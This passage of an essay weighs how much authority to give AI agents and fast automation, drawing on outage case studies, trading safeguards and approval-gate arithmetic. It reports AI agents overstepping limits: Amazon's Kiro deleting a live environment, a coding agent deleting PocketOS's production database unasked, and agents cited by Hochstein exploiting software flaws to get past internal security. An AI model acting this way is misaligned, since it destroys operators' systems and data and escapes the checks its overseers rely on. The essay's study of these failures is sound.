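| Survey | Who ran or published it | Who answered | What it asked about authority | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England | Two financial regulators | About 100 UK firms | How much autonomy the firm's agents have | 2% high |
| Avalara, in Journal of Accountancy | Tax-software company | Over 1,500 finance leaders who had used agents | Whether AI acts alone in each of seven processes | Under 15% in six, 19% in one |
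| theCUBE, in Faye | Technology media company | 19 leaders with agents in production | Whether agents may take high-risk actions without a person | None |
| IDC, in Microsoft's *How Frontier Firms use agentic AI to gain an edge* | Market researcher, cited by a seller of agents | Financial institutions | Whether agents *should* have full autonomy | About 4% |

Each question sets a different threshold. An agent that restarts servers under a standing permission would count as acting alone in Avalara's sense, but probably not as taking a high-risk action or having full autonomy. So even if few organisations report full autonomy, agents may still have a good deal of authority within set limits. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that members, many of them from large banks, noted in June that firms rely widely on a human in the loop but that this may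 not be practical everywhere.

### Labour, alerts, shortages and fashion

Organisations may give agents authority for reasons other than speed. Google expects AI to quadruple the amount of code its engineers produce, and Papapanagiotou and colleagues argue that agents must start making changes themselves to "hold the cost of operations steady". If incidents grew in proportion to code, a team of the same size could handle only a quarter of them, and agents would have to handle the rest even if none were urgent.

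Saving on wages is a good reason to let agents investigate incidents, but it's rarely a reason to let them act alone during an outage. Suppose an engineer costs $120 an hour and an agent saves an hour of investigation on each of 1,000 incidents a year. The company saves $120,000, and the agent needs only read-only access. Removing a 12-minute approval saves only $24 of the engineer's time per incident, compared with $60,000 in lost sales at the shop. Wage savings matter more when decisions are small and numerous, like a fast retailer's price changes.

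The number of alerts is a separate problem. Ramakrishnan told Stevens that some customers received millions of alerts a day and that one had a 900-person chat channel just for sorting incidents. At 30 seconds each, a million alerts would take more than 1,000 people an eight-hour day to read. No company will employ that many people to read alerts, so software has to do the sorting. Once it has grouped the alerts into a few dozen real incidents, though, people may well be able to approve the repairs. Alert volume is therefore a much clearer reason for autonomous triage (deciding which alerts matter) than for autonomous repair.

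A shortage of skilled staff can look like a need for speed, because problems wait longer when few people can solve them. *Democratizing Incident Response with AI at Riot Games* (Stewart, 2026) describes how a team at the games company used AI to give junior engineers knowledge they previously had to page a senior engineer to get. This shortens the wait and leaves a person in charge. Ramakrishnan also says that companies "cannot hire at scale", but he sells an alternative to hiring.

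Palcuie adds that being woken at night is miserable, a motive for using agents that surveys of executives are likely to miss. Engineers might welcome an agent that handles a 3 a.m. rollback even if the outage costs the company almost nothing, and they would have more time to prevent the next one. But Palcuie also worries that engineers who no longer suffer from a fault have less reason to fix it permanently, and that new engineers lose the easy incidents they would have learned from.

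Fashion probably explains part of the adoption. Palcuie mentions friends whose bosses tell them to "do something with AI", and knows of at least ten companies that sell AI for incident response. In *An agentic bank?*, Alexander and Xiao (2026) warn that banks' claims of adoption deserve caution because there is no clear definition of an agent or way to measure the return. Avalara's figures fit this explanation. Nearly 90% of the finance leaders reported some return, but only 38% described it as "at scale", and over 90% felt pressure to show a return. Fashion gives a company a reason to announce an agent, but the company can do that with an agent that only makes recommendations.

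So explanations other than speed account for much of the spread of agents, particularly those that only investigate or advise. The value of a fast response most clearly influences a smaller group of decisions, such as giving agents standing permission to make routine repairs and letting conventional programs trade without approval. Even for routine repairs, the motives are hard to separate, because an agent that restarts a server at night reduces downtime, saves wages and lets staff sleep.

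An organisation could separate concern about lost sales from a shortage of staff by looking at when its agents may act alone. If it cares mainly about lost sales, it should give agents more freedom during the busiest hours, when each minute of delay costs most, unless mistakes also cost proportionately more then. If it is short of staff, it should give them more freedom at night, when fewer customers are affected but no staff are awake.

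## Failures and rescues at machine speed

Surveys can show how much authority organisations give their software, but not what its mistakes cost. The best evidence on cost comes from a few failures large or visible enough that a regulator or the company itself explained them in detail. These accounts give real figures for D, the damage in the approval-gate rule. Most of the failures involve conventional automation rather than AI agents, but they show how fast damage builds up and how hard it can be to stop a fast system that has gone wrong.

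### Stopping first or diagnosing first

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million after installing software incorrectly. In its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) traced the loss to one of eight servers.

Knight's order router split up customers' orders and sent the pieces to exchanges at high speed. It needed new code for a trading programme that the New York Stock Exchange was opening that day. Staff began installing the code on 27 July, but a technician missed the eighth server. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005 Knight had moved the part of Power Peg that counted completed trades, without retesting the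 rest. On the eighth server, the setting therefore started Power Peg, which kept sending orders after it had filled the customer's request.

Starting at 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened at 9:30, 212 customer orders set off more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

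Senior staff saw the positions building up at the open. The account holding them had a $2 million limit, which Knight would have passed in less than a second if the positions grew evenly. But Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. Its monitoring screen raised no alarm, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians looked for the fault while the orders continued. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which caused those servers to start running Power Peg too.

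The loss averaged about $10 million a minute, roughly 2,000 times the figure for the hypothetical online shop. If it grew evenly, disconnecting after five minutes would have saved about $400 million. Disconnecting on a suspicion would have lost Knight some customers' business, but almost certainly far less than that. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half the volume and the price moved by over 10%, so some other investors traded at worse prices and some at better ones. According to the SEC (2013), Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges, under 3% of what it had already lost.

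On 6 May 2010, software at a Chicago exchange stopped a runaway fall in prices without anyone diagnosing it. American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes that day, in what is now called the flash crash. *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy* (Duffy, 2010), delivered to the US Senate, gives a second-by-second account of trading at CME, the futures exchange Duffy chaired. At 1:45 p.m. Chicago time, a future on the S&P 500 share index fell 12.75 points, or more than 1%, in about half a second.

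Part of the fall was a chain reaction of the kind Hall fears from AI agents, though simple rules produced it. Some investors had placed stop orders, which sell automatically once the price drops to a chosen level, so that they didn't have to watch the market. A stop order for 150 contracts at 1,062 pushed the price down to 1,060.25. That triggered other stop orders, which pushed the price to 1,059. This triggered another stop order for 150 contracts, which pushed the price to 1,056.

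More stop orders were about to follow when CME's software paused trading for five seconds. Traders could enter, change or cancel most kinds of order during the pause, but no trades took place. The future reopened at 1,056.75 and rose more than 40 points in the next three minutes, but some individual shares kept falling. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in the consulting firm Accenture at 1:46:10, but Duffy believes orders then moved to other exchanges without similar protection. Accenture's price reached one cent at 1:47:54, almost two and a half minutes after the future began to recover. Anyone who sold at that price lost nearly all the shares' value, unless an exchange later cancelled the trade.

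The pause is good but not conclusive evidence that automatic action can limit harm. Duffy was crediting his own company's software, and the largest fund that tracks the same index turned around at about the same moment without such a pause. Traders keep the two prices close together, though, so the pause in one market may have helped the other.

No person could have approved the pause in time, but approval wasn't necessary because an unneeded pause would have delayed trading by only five seconds. The software also didn't have to work out why prices were falling. Staff of the two US market regulators published their full findings on 30 September, nearly five months later, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Kirilenko and co-authors examined more than 15,000 trading accounts and concluded that high-frequency traders hadn't triggered the crash, but that their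 response to heavy selling had made prices more volatile. A supervisor who had to understand all that before acting would have been months too late. At Knight, the orders kept going out while people tried to understand the problem.

### Updates that reached everyone at once

The security company CrowdStrike released new versions of its main program in stages, first to its own computers, then to early adopters, then to everyone. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But CrowdStrike sent small files describing suspicious behaviour to all customers at once, so that it could respond to new threats "at operational speed", according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024).

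On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released one of these files at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. The file crashed millions of Windows devices, The Hacker News (2024) reported. Withdrawing it protected computers that hadn't yet received it, but didn't fix those that had already crashed. It took until 29 July for about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows installations to be back online.

According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), a new feature was defined as having 21 inputs, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20. In testing and in four releases between March and April, the 21st input was set to accept any value, so the program never tried to read it and the error went unnoticed. The July file required a particular value for that input, which made the program read past the end of its data and crash Windows. An automatic checker had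 approved the file because it was also designed to expect 21 inputs.

CrowdStrike had relied on the checker, earlier tests and earlier successful releases, none of which provided evidence about an input that nothing had yet used. A human approver might well have missed the fault too, since the file matched its written definition. Sending the file to 1% of computers first would very likely have exposed the fault and cut the number of crashes by about 99%. Staged release works like an approval gate, with the first few computers serving as the test, and it should catch most faults as obvious as a crash.

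It does take time, which could matter a great deal if an attack is already spreading. The July file was only meant to collect data on possible new attack techniques, so a few hours' delay would probably have done customers little harm. CrowdStrike used the fast process for every file of this type, whether or not it was urgent.

*A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) reports that some hurried patches for security flaws that AI uncovers have also caused system failures. AI contributed to those outages by giving people more to fix, which is a different problem from an agent making a bad change by itself. A count of "AI-related outages" could easily mix the two.

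### When the repair tools fail too

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, runs a database service called DynamoDB that many of its other services depend on. Programs find DynamoDB through address records. AWS keeps hundreds of thousands of these records and updates them constantly as it adds machines and existing ones fail. People couldn't do this by hand, so one program writes plans for the records, and three independent copies of another program apply them.

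In October 2025, one copy ran unusually slowly, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use. By the time it reached the main address record, another copy had installed a much newer plan, and the slow copy overwrote it with its own older plan. The faster copy then deleted that older plan as out of date, which removed every address for DynamoDB in AWS's Northern Virginia region and left the records in a state that no copy could repair.

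| Time (Pacific) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | The address record becomes empty |
| 12:38 a.m. | Engineers identify the cause |
| 1:15 a.m. | Temporary measures restore important internal tools |
| 2:25 a.m. | Engineers finish restoring the addresses |
| 4:14 a.m. | Engineers begin restarting an overloaded system that manages servers |
| 5:28 a.m. | Customers can start new servers again, with limits |
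| 9:36 a.m. | Engineers switch off a second automatic system that is removing working capacity |
| 2:20 p.m. | AWS's date for the end of the event |

ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025) put the disruption at more than 15 hours and listed Slack, Atlassian and Snapchat among the services affected. AWS engineers started work immediately but needed 50 minutes to find the cause and another 107 to restore the addresses. A person on the loop helps only if the controls still work when the system fails, and some of the tools the engineers needed had failed along with DynamoDB. Many customers also couldn't sign in to AWS's control panel until 1:25 a.m., so their own engineers had less chance to respond.

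The second automatic system caused part of the failure and slowed the recovery. It checks the health of equipment that spreads traffic across servers and removes anything that fails. That morning, new servers were coming into service before their network settings had arrived. They failed one check and passed the next, so the system kept removing healthy equipment and putting it back. Monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m., but engineers didn't switch off the automatic removal until 9:36, nearly three hours later.

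It's hard to say whether an AI agent would have done better. It might have found the empty record in less than 50 minutes. But AWS had no established procedure for the overloaded system that manages servers, and its engineers worked carefully to avoid causing more trouble. An agent with permission to restart machines could have saved an hour or made the overload worse.

### Two agents with too much access

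The most prominent report of an agent causing an outage at a cloud provider is disputed. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* retells what four people told the *Financial Times*. They said that in December 2025, AWS engineers let Amazon's Kiro make changes to a system that customers used, and Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment". They said the interruption lasted 13 hours.

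Amazon called the interruption brief and blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls. It said the interruption affected one service in one region and that no customer contacted the company about it. The service shows customers what they are spending, and an AWS spokesperson said the region was in mainland China.

The two accounts conflict less than they first appear to. Amazon acknowledged that AI tools were involved, though it called this a coincidence, and it did not deny the deletion in its statements. Kiro asks for permission by default, but Amazon said the engineer had broader access than expected. According to the *Financial Times*, the agent had the engineer's access and nobody else had to approve the change. The permissions made the outage possible, the engineer let the agent proceed, and the agent chose a drastic fix. Amazon is right that any tool or person with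 the same access could have done the same damage, but that doesn't show that an experienced engineer would have chosen to delete the system.

Both accounts call for some scepticism, since Amazon sells Kiro and the newspaper's sources were anonymous. Amazon's explanation is less informative than its response, which was to restore an approval gate by making peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The newspaper also reported a second outage, involving another Amazon agent, and quoted a senior employee who called both outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon says the claim that a second event affected AWS is entirely false.

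The April 2026 incident at PocketOS, a start-up whose software runs car-rental businesses, is less disputed. A coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a test environment when it found that a login credential didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the start-up's cloud provider, without asking anyone, according to Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026). The volume held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

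TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, blamed the surrounding systems more than the agent. The agent's access token worked on both live and test systems. Railway let a single command delete a volume without confirmation, and it kept the backups on the same volume as the data. Nothing suggests that a person's instruction was at fault. The agent guessed when it should have asked, and its permissions allowed the guess to cause an outage. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* cautions that part of this account comes from the chatbot itself.

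A person watching the agent would have had nine seconds to understand the command and stop it. A confirmation step would have had a much better chance, and it would have cost almost nothing because no customer was waiting for the test job. The other failures with a missing check look similar:

| Failure | Check that would probably have prevented or limited it | What the check would have delayed |
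|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | A second technician compares all eight servers | Nothing, if done before the code was needed |
| CrowdStrike | A small group of computers receives the file first | Data on a possible attack technique, by some hours |
| AWS, October 2025 | Software checks the plan's age again before installing it | An address update, by a moment |
| AWS, December 2025 | A second engineer reviews the deletion | Work on a cost-reporting service |
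| PocketOS | The cloud provider asks for confirmation | A routine test job |

These organisations should have placed their checks at points where waiting cost little, unlike the online shop, which loses $5,000 for every minute it waits for approval. This is easier to see in hindsight, because an organisation has to check every change and most changes are fine. But if a technician costs $120 an hour and takes 15 minutes to compare the servers, each check costs $30, and Knight could have paid for 15 million checks with the money it lost that morning. The case for checking is weaker for CrowdStrike, because delaying every file would also delay the urgent ones.

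### Should an agent respond first?

In the blog post *On-Call is Now Theatre*, Boris Tane argues that agents should take over most on-call work. They would investigate alerts, fix what they can and page a person only when stuck, handing over the evidence they had gathered. Tane, who has founded a company based on this idea, doesn't expect most teams to adopt it.

Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, agrees that agents will fix many incidents but worries about those they can't. A system that can deal with many kinds of trouble has to be complex itself, a principle known as Ashby's law. The complexity that lets agents attempt this job also makes them hard to predict. When an agent can't handle an incident, engineers have to understand the agent's behaviour as well as the original fault. Hochstein thinks unexpected behaviour by complex control systems contributes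 to the worst failures, and gives the Boeing 737 MAX accidents as an example.

Agents may also pursue a goal in ways no colleague would. Hochstein cites an incident at OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which agents used previously unknown software flaws to get past internal security so they could finish their work. OpenAI described the incident at a security conference. Hochstein expects more capable models to be even harder to predict, because they won't be any more human.

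Hochstein predicts an incident in which an agent tries a repair that makes things worse, then tries others. People join late and find a system the agent has already changed several times. They may even have to work against the agent while it keeps trying more repairs.

Tane's plan avoids this only if the agent can recognize problems it can't handle. The misdiagnosis Palcuie kept having to correct is a reason to doubt that it can, because nothing prompts an agent to page someone once it has settled on the wrong cause.

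Engineers can make the same kind of mistake. Knight's technicians spread the fault to seven more servers by acting on a wrong diagnosis, and AWS's engineers had to work against their own automation in an incident that involved no AI agent. Strange incidents count against agents only if agents make them more frequent or longer. Suppose the online shop has ten serious incidents a year, and an agent with standing permission saves 12 minutes on each one it can fix. Over five years, it fixes 49 of the 50 and saves nearly ten hours. If it prolongs the remaining incident by more than that, the shop would have done better without it. An extra ten hours is plausible for a bad outage, so even if Hochstein is right about the worst incident and Tane is right about almost all the others, the agent could either save or lose time overall.

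Hochstein's strongest point is about how to stop the agent. AWS's engineers could switch off a single-purpose system, and they knew what would happen when they did. An agent may look for another route when one is blocked, as the agents in the OpenAI incident did. Engineers should therefore be able to stop it by removing its access, instead of relying on it to follow a new instruction.

A team can also let the agent respond first without letting it change anything, much as Somarouthu and the rest of the Kiro team do. That gives people the evidence Tane wants and rules out most of Hochstein's scenario, but adds a wait before each repair.

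### The successes nobody reports

These failures became public because the SEC investigated Knight, millions of people noticed the CrowdStrike and AWS outages, employees talked to a newspaper about Kiro, and Crane wrote a long post about PocketOS. Nobody has much reason to write about an agent that correctly rolls back a release at three in the morning. Companies that sell agents do publish successes, but they choose which ones.

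Smaller failures are missing from the public record too. In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks mistakenly kept using test data after a weekend exercise, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. The SEC described this as background to the far larger loss ten months later. Other firms have presumably had accidents of that size that never appeared in a public order.

Five published failures can't give an error rate, because nobody has counted the actions they came from. The rate would be one in 200 if there were 1,000 actions, and one in 200 million if there were a billion.

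Published cases also make the average mistake look more expensive than it is. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 mistakes, of which 990 cost $10,000 each and ten cost $10 million each. The average is about $110,000, but if only the ten largest become public, a reader would estimate D at $10 million. With the shop's usual figures, the approval gate would then seem to save $200,000 per action, but it saves about $2,200. Since the delay costs $60,000, the shop would keep a gate it should remove.

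Databases of AI incidents don't solve this, because they rely largely on press reports. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its incident monitor, has an AI-written summary that mentions significant data loss, though The Verge reported that PocketOS eventually recovered the data. The AI Incident Database reproduces an article from Cyber Security News that dates the event to Friday 25 April. But 25 April was a Saturday, and Crane's post from that day says the deletion happened "yesterday afternoon". The wrong date is harmless, but it shows that a database may repeat an article without independently checking it.

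By contrast, an operator's own records tend to understate the risk of disaster, because a few hundred actions may not include a rare one. The operator can use its records to estimate how often the agent is wrong and the published cases to see how bad a mistake could be. The shop can check whether its agent's access token can delete the backups without knowing how often agents delete databases.

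## Rules and technical limits on fast automation

An operator who doesn't know how often an agent makes mistakes can still limit how much it does before somebody notices a mistake. Exchanges and financial regulators have the most experience with such limits. Some of their measures reduce the advantage of being slightly faster, which gives firms less reason to skip checks. Others stop automated activity once it passes a set limit. Engineers use similar limits in cloud and retail operations.

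### Trading in batches

To make tiny speed advantages less valuable, Budish and colleagues proposed that exchanges hold frequent batch auctions instead of handling messages one at a time. The exchange collects orders for a short period and then matches them all at once. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) gives an example in which buyers want 20 shares at 10.00 Taiwan dollars and 50 more at 9.99, while sellers offer 50 at 10.00 and 50 more at 10.01. The auction trades 20 shares at 10.00, and the remaining orders wait for the next auction.

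Suppose an exchange holds an auction every 100 milliseconds, and news has made a market maker's offer nine cents too cheap. A rival's order to buy arrives 10 milliseconds after the news, and the market maker's cancellation arrives one millisecond later. In continuous trading, the rival would always buy at the old price. With auctions, it can trade against the offer only if an auction falls within that millisecond, a 1% chance. Even then, other fast firms may have bid in the same auction and pushed the price up towards its fair value.

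In the earlier example of two firms competing for $10 million a year, each had a reason to pay $3 million for a faster connection. If the connection saves one millisecond, auctions would reduce its value to about $100,000 a year (1% of $10 million), and neither firm would buy it.

The Taiwan Stock Exchange made the opposite change on 23 March 2020, when it replaced auctions held every five seconds with continuous trading. Indriawan and colleagues compared its 100 largest stocks with Korean stocks, which had gone through the same early months of the pandemic. After the switch, market makers in Taiwan lost more to better-informed or faster traders, as the arms-race model predicts. Their other costs and profits fell by less than these losses rose, so investors paid more to trade. Trading costs rose mainly in frequently traded stocks and hardly changed in the least traded ones. Some measures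 of how accurately prices reflect information improved and others got worse.

Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reaches the opposite conclusion about the same switch. It reports narrower spreads and more stable prices under continuous trading, using Hong Kong as the comparison. I give the academic study more weight because Citadel Securities is a large, fast market maker with an interest in the answer. Neither study can settle the question, though, because both cover a single exchange that changed its rules at the start of a pandemic.

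Both studies found that trading volume rose after the switch. Exchanges earn money from volume, and races add to it, so an exchange could lose revenue by adopting auctions even if investors gained. Indriawan and colleagues offer this as one reason so few exchanges have tried auctions. The American operator Cboe won approval in 2021 to hold auctions on one of its smaller exchanges, but planned to keep continuous trading alongside them.

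### A delay of 350 microseconds

A speed bump is a smaller change, in which an exchange deliberately delays some or all of the messages it receives. The best-known one is at IEX, an American exchange that sends incoming orders through a long coil of cable to delay them by 350 microseconds. US rules protect an exchange's displayed prices only if they are immediately available, and the SEC had interpreted "immediate" as ruling out any deliberate delay. When IEX applied to become a full exchange, the SEC (2016) decided to allow delays too short to impair fair access to prices, according to *SEC Approves IEX's Registration as National Securities Exchange, Updates Automated Trading Interpretation*.

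IEX's delay works because the exchange can update some hidden orders, which follow the best price across all exchanges, without waiting. Delaying every message equally wouldn't change who wins a race. Suppose the best price changes, a fast firm's order reaches IEX 100 microseconds later, and IEX learns of the change after 200 microseconds. The delay holds the firm's order until 450 microseconds after the change, and by then IEX has corrected the hidden orders.

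When IEX became a full exchange in 2016, it added stocks in alphabetical order, which let researchers compare stocks that had already moved with those still waiting. Hu (2018), in *Intentional Access Delays, Market Quality, and Price Discovery*, found that trading costs fell on average and that market makers lost less to faster traders. The effect on how quickly prices absorb information was mixed. Zhu (2022) studied the same phase-in and also found better liquidity and fewer trades at out-of-date prices. But IEX had been delaying orders since 2013, when it was a private trading venue. The studies therefore measure what happened when a venue with a speed bump became an exchange, which isn't quite the same as adding a speed bump.

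The Canadian exchange TSX Alpha had a worse result. In September 2015 it began delaying most orders by a random one to three milliseconds, but let traders pay a higher fee to place and cancel certain large orders without delay. *The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley and colleagues, 2017) describes how fast firms used this exemption. A big investor who wants more shares than any one exchange is offering usually sends orders to several at once. A fast firm with an offer on Alpha could see the investor's trades on the other exchanges and cancel its offer before the delayed order arrived.

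Chen and colleagues found that this raised the total cost of trading in Canada and made the supply of offers less resilient. Fast firms gained at the expense of slower ones. Alpha changed its fees at the same time, but the researchers compared it with another exchange that had nearly identical fees. The two differed only when exempt orders were present. Anderson and colleagues (2018) studied the same event and found no direct effect on spreads. Alpha has since replaced the random delay with a fixed one-millisecond delay, according to TSX.

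Trading firms keep their spending on speed secret, so it's also hard to tell from market data whether speed bumps reduce it. Khapko and Zoican (2019), in *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?*, tested this with 56 management students in Toronto. Groups of three raced each other and a computerised market maker for a prize over 32 rounds. Before each round, they could keep their money or spend it on a shorter expected delay. Without a speed bump, they spent 75% of it on speed. A bump that also delayed the market maker made no difference, while one that delayed only the students cut their spending by 20%. Longer bumps cut it further.

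Most of the spending remained because the students were also racing each other, and a delay that applies to all three doesn't change that race. Longer delays can even increase the demand for speed, as in *A Model of Strategic High-Frequency Trading and For-Profit Exchanges with Intentional Delays* (Aoyagi, 2021). Whether a delay reduces or increases that demand therefore depends on its design, and exchanges choose designs that attract business.

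None of these measures would give a person time to approve a trade. They could still affect oversight, because a firm that gains little from saving a millisecond has less reason to drop a check that takes that long. The idea might also work for online retailers. Brown and MacKay estimated that differences in speed raised prices by about 5%, so a rule that made all retailers update prices at the same hour might remove that increase, though customers would wait longer for some price cuts. The idea has no equivalent for cloud outages or cyberattacks, because a regulator can't set when a fault occurs or an intruder acts.

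### Halting a market

A circuit breaker stops activity automatically when a measured limit is passed. American exchanges halt all stock trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close. They halt it again at 13%, and at 20% they stop trading for the rest of the day. Another rule pauses trading in a single stock if its price moves too far too quickly.

A halt gives slower buyers time to arrive. In the earlier example, agents sold in one-second rounds and each drop in price caused another 90% as large, so prices fell almost 10% before the buyers, who needed five minutes, were ready. A five-minute halt triggered by a 3% fall would begin after the fourth round, when prices were down about 3.4%, and the buyers would be ready when trading resumed. CME's pause during the 2010 flash crash is an encouraging real example, and it lasted only five seconds.

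The main objection to trading halts is that the prospect of a halt can cause the selling it is meant to prevent, which economists call the magnet effect. An investor who must sell today and sees the market down 6% may sell immediately for fear of a halt at 7%. If enough investors do the same, they trigger the halt. Subrahmanyam made this argument in a 1994 theoretical paper.

China's experience in January 2016 is the usual evidence that an approaching trading halt can cause a rush to sell. A new rule halted share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. The market hit both limits on the rule's first day, 4 January, and again on 7 January, when it fell from the first limit to the second within about two minutes of reopening. Regulators suspended the rule that night. With only two percentage points between the limits, anyone who waited after the first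 halt risked being unable to sell until the next day. But Chinese shares were also falling for other reasons, so the rush may have had more than one cause.

The American halts of March 2020 are weaker evidence that investors rush to trade before a halt. The 7% limit stopped trading on four days that month. On three of them, prices reached it within about five minutes of the opening, mostly in response to overnight news, so investors had little time to see a halt coming. A group of exchanges and trading firms that reviewed the halts concluded in 2021 that they had worked as intended. Yet the index ended two of the four days down 9.5% and 12%, so a halt doesn't guarantee that buyers will return.

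The design probably explains some of the difference. Investors have little reason to rush to sell before a pause of a few seconds, because they can sell almost immediately afterwards, but they have a strong reason to sell before a halt that might last until the next day. AI agents could make this rush worse if they learn to predict halts and sell earlier than people would. But even a flawed halt may be better than none if faulty software, not bad news, is causing the selling.

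### Blocking one firm's orders

SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange, which can stop a faulty program without the drastic step of halting the whole market. A broker's system must reject orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, and orders that look like mistakes because of their price, size or repetition. The broker must control these checks itself, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

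The rule ended naked access, a practice in which some brokers let customers send orders to exchanges without checking them first. Checks take time, so a broker that added them alone could have lost its fastest customers to one that didn't. This resembles the game in which two firms both remove their approval gates. Once every broker had to check orders, none could win business by skipping the checks, although brokers could still compete to make them faster.

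A limit of this kind caps D, but only if it can block orders. If a faulty program can buy no more than $2 million of shares and their price then falls by 10%, the firm loses at most $200,000, however fast the program trades. Knight Capital's limit could not block orders in 2012, even though the SEC's rule was already in force.

EU rules on algorithmic trading, which took effect in January 2018, also require a kill function that lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its outstanding orders on any or all of the exchanges it uses. This helps when a program malfunctions without exceeding a preset limit, but somebody has to notice the problem and decide to act. If that took three minutes, a firm losing money at Knight's average rate of about $10 million a minute would lose about $30 million.

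A kill function also can't undo completed trades, and cancelling every order can itself do harm. Suppose a firm has bought $50 million of shares and is about to sell a matching future to protect itself. If it cancels all its orders then, it will hold the shares without that protection. A good procedure therefore has to specify who may use the kill function and how to handle the remaining positions.

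### Limits inside a company

An online shop can build similar limits into its own systems. For actions within an agent's bounded authority, h falls to zero because the agent already has permission. Most of the other safeguards reduce D:

| Safeguard | Effect in the approval-gate rule | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Short list of permitted actions | Lowers p by removing some wrong choices, and D by removing the most dangerous ones | The right repair isn't on the list |
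| Release to a small share of traffic first | Lowers D, but adds a few minutes | The fault appears only under full load, or days later |
| Automatic rollback | Lowers D by shortening the damage | The monitoring doesn't measure the harm, or the action can't be undone |
| Rate limit | Lowers D by leaving most systems untouched | An emergency requires a large change at once |
| Spending cap | Puts a ceiling on one part of D | The harm is lost sales or data, not spending |

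A trial on a small share of traffic has its own delay and catch rate. Suppose the shop's checkout is down and an agent has a repair that it would install everywhere if there were no gate. The shop instead tries the repair on 5% of traffic for five minutes, a trial that exposes 80% of bad repairs. If the repair is good, the other 95% of customers wait five more minutes for it. At $5,000 per minute, that delay costs 0.95 × 5 × $5,000 = $23,750.

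With a 4% error rate and $2 million at stake, mistakes cost the shop an average of $80,000 per action if nothing stops them. The trial stops 80% of bad repairs, and those do only 5% of the damage they would have done. The trial prevents 0.8 × 0.95 × $80,000 = $60,800 of damage per action, for a net gain of about $37,000. Human approval costs $60,000 in delay and prevents only $40,000 of damage.

The trial also makes a person's approval less valuable, because it leaves only about $19,200 of expected damage. An approver who catches half the remaining mistakes saves less than $10,000. With $20 million at stake, the same approver would save $96,000, so the $60,000 delay would still be worthwhile. These savings assume that a person is as good at spotting the mistakes that survive the trial as at spotting others, but the surviving mistakes tend to be less obvious.

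Automatic rollback depends heavily on what the shop measures. If the share of failed payments rises from 1% to 10% after a change, software can reverse the change within a minute. But if a new release charges too much sales tax, payments still succeed, so nothing triggers the rollback. Once the shop discovers the error, restoring the old release stops further overcharging, but staff still have to refund the customers.

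Rate limits delay recovery most when the most servers need fixing. Suppose an agent may restart ten of the shop's 100 servers every ten minutes. If the restarts are a mistake, the agent breaks ten servers instead of 100. But if all 100 need restarting, the last group waits 90 minutes. The shop could let an engineer lift the limit in an emergency. This would bring back human approval for those rare cases while letting the agent keep doing small restarts on its own.

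Similarly, a spending cap doesn't stop an agent from pursuing the wrong fix. Palcuie's agent kept requesting more servers when the fault was elsewhere. A cap of $1,000 an hour would have limited the bill, but customers would have kept seeing errors. Capping each agent separately can also allow a large total, since 20 agents with that cap can together spend $20,000 an hour.

The shop can sometimes replace an irreversible action with a reversible one, although none of these safeguards makes the original action reversible. In the earlier table, the agent wanted to delete stored data to free space, with $20 million at stake. Human approval would cost $60,000 in delay and still leave an average of $400,000 in damage from mistakes the approver misses, for a total of $460,000. If the agent instead took 20 minutes to move the data to cheaper storage, the delay would cost $100,000, but the shop would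 avoid almost all the damage because staff could move the data back. The same approach works for a payment that the shop can hold for an hour before sending, but not for a completed trade.

The limits also have to be outside the agent's control. An access token that couldn't delete volumes would have stopped PocketOS's agent, whatever the agent decided to do.

### What regulators propose for agents

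Regulators now have to decide whether limits designed for predictable programs will work for agents. Jakubowski (2026), in *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales*, reported in February that financial firms had told the Bank of England that traditional controls were coming under strain as agents moved into core processes. Breeden expressed a similar view in June 2026, saying that it was "unlikely to be realistic" for a person to approve every agent action.

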